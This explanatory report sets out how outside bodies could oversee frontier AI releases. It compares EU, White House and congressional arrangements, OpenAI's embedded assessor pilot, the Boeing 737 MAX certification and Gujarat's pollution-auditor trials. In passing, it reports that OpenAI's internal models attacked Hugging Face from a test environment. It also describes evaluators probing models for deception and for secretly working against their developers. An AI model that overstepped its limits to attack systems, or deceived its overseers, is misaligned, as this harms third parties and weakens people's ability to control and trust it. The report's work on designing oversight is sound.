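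### What outsiders can do now, and what Congress may add

Few outsiders can block an AI release at present, and most can only report what they find.

| Arrangement | Who tests the model | What the outsider can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company, and the European Commission if it chooses | Restrict or withdraw a model, but not approve it in advance | In force |
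| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Monitor safety | Voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approves each advanced model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government can block a release | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model | Bill |
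| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organisations | Report to OpenAI and, within limits, the public | Pilot |

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and if those aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

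That gives the Commission something close to a veto, but it can normally use this power only after a model is on the market. The Act generally exempts research and testing before that point, so it is unclear how far the Commission's powers reach when a model does damage inside its developer's own test environment, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on the companies' cooperation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December they agreed to dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

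- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the year's hacking incidents. But a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because, as Stan points out, nothing sets a date for the auditors to finish. The published commitments also don't let an auditor stop a release.

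The three bills in Congress would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, so a company could not release one just because officials had failed to act.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Until then, officials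 could stop a model but would lack the testing system they need to decide when to do so.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, which makes it the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

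### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of the finished model also do not show whether the company monitors its internal models properly. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

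On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations:

- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within the access it has.
- Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months.
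- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is spending six weeks on whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

The first three are much closer to auditors than Goodfire is. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the help.

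Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce's staff can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

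Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't work, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. No regulator or outside arbitrator takes part, so OpenAI and the directors of its nonprofit make the final decision.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for confidential information to be removed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because those models caused the worst incidents of the summer. But the committee, OpenAI's main internal check, will receive the complete report and can halt a release. The pilot therefore gives the committee a new source of evidence that doesn't come from the company's executives.

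Apollo Research has similar limits. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights like this "meta-transparency" rights, and they're useful because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

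Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this is far from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair response for a first attempt, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But an employee worried about a launch is unlikely to raise the concern through a process that alerts their employer.

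*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September also give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal good practice for security flaws. But if assessors find that a model is unsafe to release, a long wait could keep the public from learning of it until after the launch.

### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

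An outside body that lacks staff can delegate its authority to people inside the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has done this for decades. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Flying in the United States had become extremely safe under this system, so delegation was not obviously a mistake.

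The FAA used to appoint individual company engineers to act on its behalf, and they reported to it directly. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit instead, and chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office supervising it had about 45 staff.

Boeing surveyed the members in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A committee of the House of Representatives published these figures in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, after two of the aircraft had crashed. Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS, which passed certification in these steps:

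1. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing designed MCAS to push the nose down automatically in rare high-speed manoeuvres.
2. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. A fault in a single sensor could now trigger it.
3. Boeing didn't send the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it. But key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not.
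4. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.
5. The FAA had at first kept the relevant safety assessment for its own engineers, but it later delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this but didn't tell the agency, and that no rule required them to.

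Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so.

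Pressure on Boeing's certifiers explains only part of this. The FAA had full legal power to refuse the aircraft and later to ground it, but in 2017 the officials who would have used that power didn't know that the software they were approving had changed. More honest certifiers would have helped only if they also had a duty to report what they knew and a safe way to do it.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 still lets Boeing choose the members of its certification unit, but requires the FAA to approve them and give them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with the unit's work face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about changes to critical systems, and the agency can't delegate its review of a critical new design until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also stopped the FAA from rewarding its executives for meeting a manufacturer's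 schedule.

Pressure on Boeing's certifiers continued after the reform. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the law found that the way Boeing managed them still made retaliation possible. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had pushed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member thought didn't meet the standards. The member had refused at first, which may mean the reform gave certifiers more confidence. Two weeks later, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual aircraft, a power the agency had taken back after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA now issue these certificates in alternate weeks, which lets officials compare the two.

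Few people were held accountable for the original certification. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the government's request.

### Changing who chose and paid pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They split 473 factories at random into two groups. One kept the old system, while the other had four changes:

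- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came mainly from their incentives rather than their skill or character.

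Some invented figures illustrate why an auditor might file a false report. Suppose an unfavorable report gives the auditor a 50% chance of losing a client worth $2 million in future fees. Honesty then costs the auditor $1 million on average. If the regulator catches 5% of false reports, and being caught costs the auditor $5 million, lying costs only $250,000 on average. The regulator would have to catch 20% of false reports to make the two costs equal. Random assignment removes the cost of honesty because the factory no longer decides whether the auditor gets more work.

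The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, which could include closing a factory, for extreme cases. Without the threat of those penalties, honest auditing might have reduced pollution much less.

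The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't fully separate their effects. But Gujarat's regulator thought the evidence was good enough to require random assignment of auditors in 2015.

Random choice works less well for deciding where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a related Gujarat experiment by the same researchers, found that inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. It is therefore better to randomise who checks a company but let the inspectors decide where to look.

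### What an outside approver of AI would need

A public body should appoint the assessors. Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Some supporters of private verification want a competitive market of verifiers, which they expect to adapt faster than fixed rules. It probably would, but Gujarat's auditors competed for clients partly by being lenient, so any competition among verifiers should be for a regulator's approval.

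Randomly assigning assessors is harder in AI because so few organisations can do the work. If four assessors cover five companies, a developer will keep meeting the same people. Assessors also need months to learn a company's systems. Fixed terms of perhaps two years would be a reasonable compromise, provided the regulator chooses the next assessor. The company would still need a right to object to a particular person on security grounds, but someone else should rule on the objection.

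Assessors should be paid from a levy on all developers, with fees that don't depend on their findings. By refusing payment from OpenAI, Transluce removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But embedded assessors also depend on the company for access, which is valuable to a research organisation. If they could lose their place next year over a harsh report, they face much the same choice as an auditor who could lose a client. The regulator should therefore guarantee their access as well as their pay.

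Somebody also has to check the assessors. In Gujarat, an engineer could check a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney, but AI has no measure of danger as simple as that. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, or see whether the assessors find faults that researchers deliberately trained into the model. Neither method would reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, so they would catch careless or dishonest assessors more reliably than mistaken ones.

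The 737 MAX shows why assessors need continued access after their first review. Boeing made its MCAS flight-control software more powerful late in certification, and an AI company could do the same with a model. Developers should have to report any significant change in a model's training, abilities or safeguards, and approval should lapse if the model no longer matches the one assessors examined. Assessors also need to talk privately to employees and study internal models, as the SAFE AI Act would allow government evaluators to do. Otherwise they will mostly see what the company knows it should show them.

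The people who test a model don't need the power to block its deployment themselves. Gujarat's auditors only reported their findings, and the regulator imposed the penalties. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on actual decisions. The full, unredacted report should therefore go to an official who can block the deployment and must respond in writing by a fixed date.

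That official also needs milder options than a total ban. The FAA hesitated to ground a whole fleet after one crash, and the Commerce Department's order in June took two Anthropic models away from every customer. An official who could limit a model to vetted users, require a specific safeguard or allow only internal testing would have less reason to wait for a disaster before acting.
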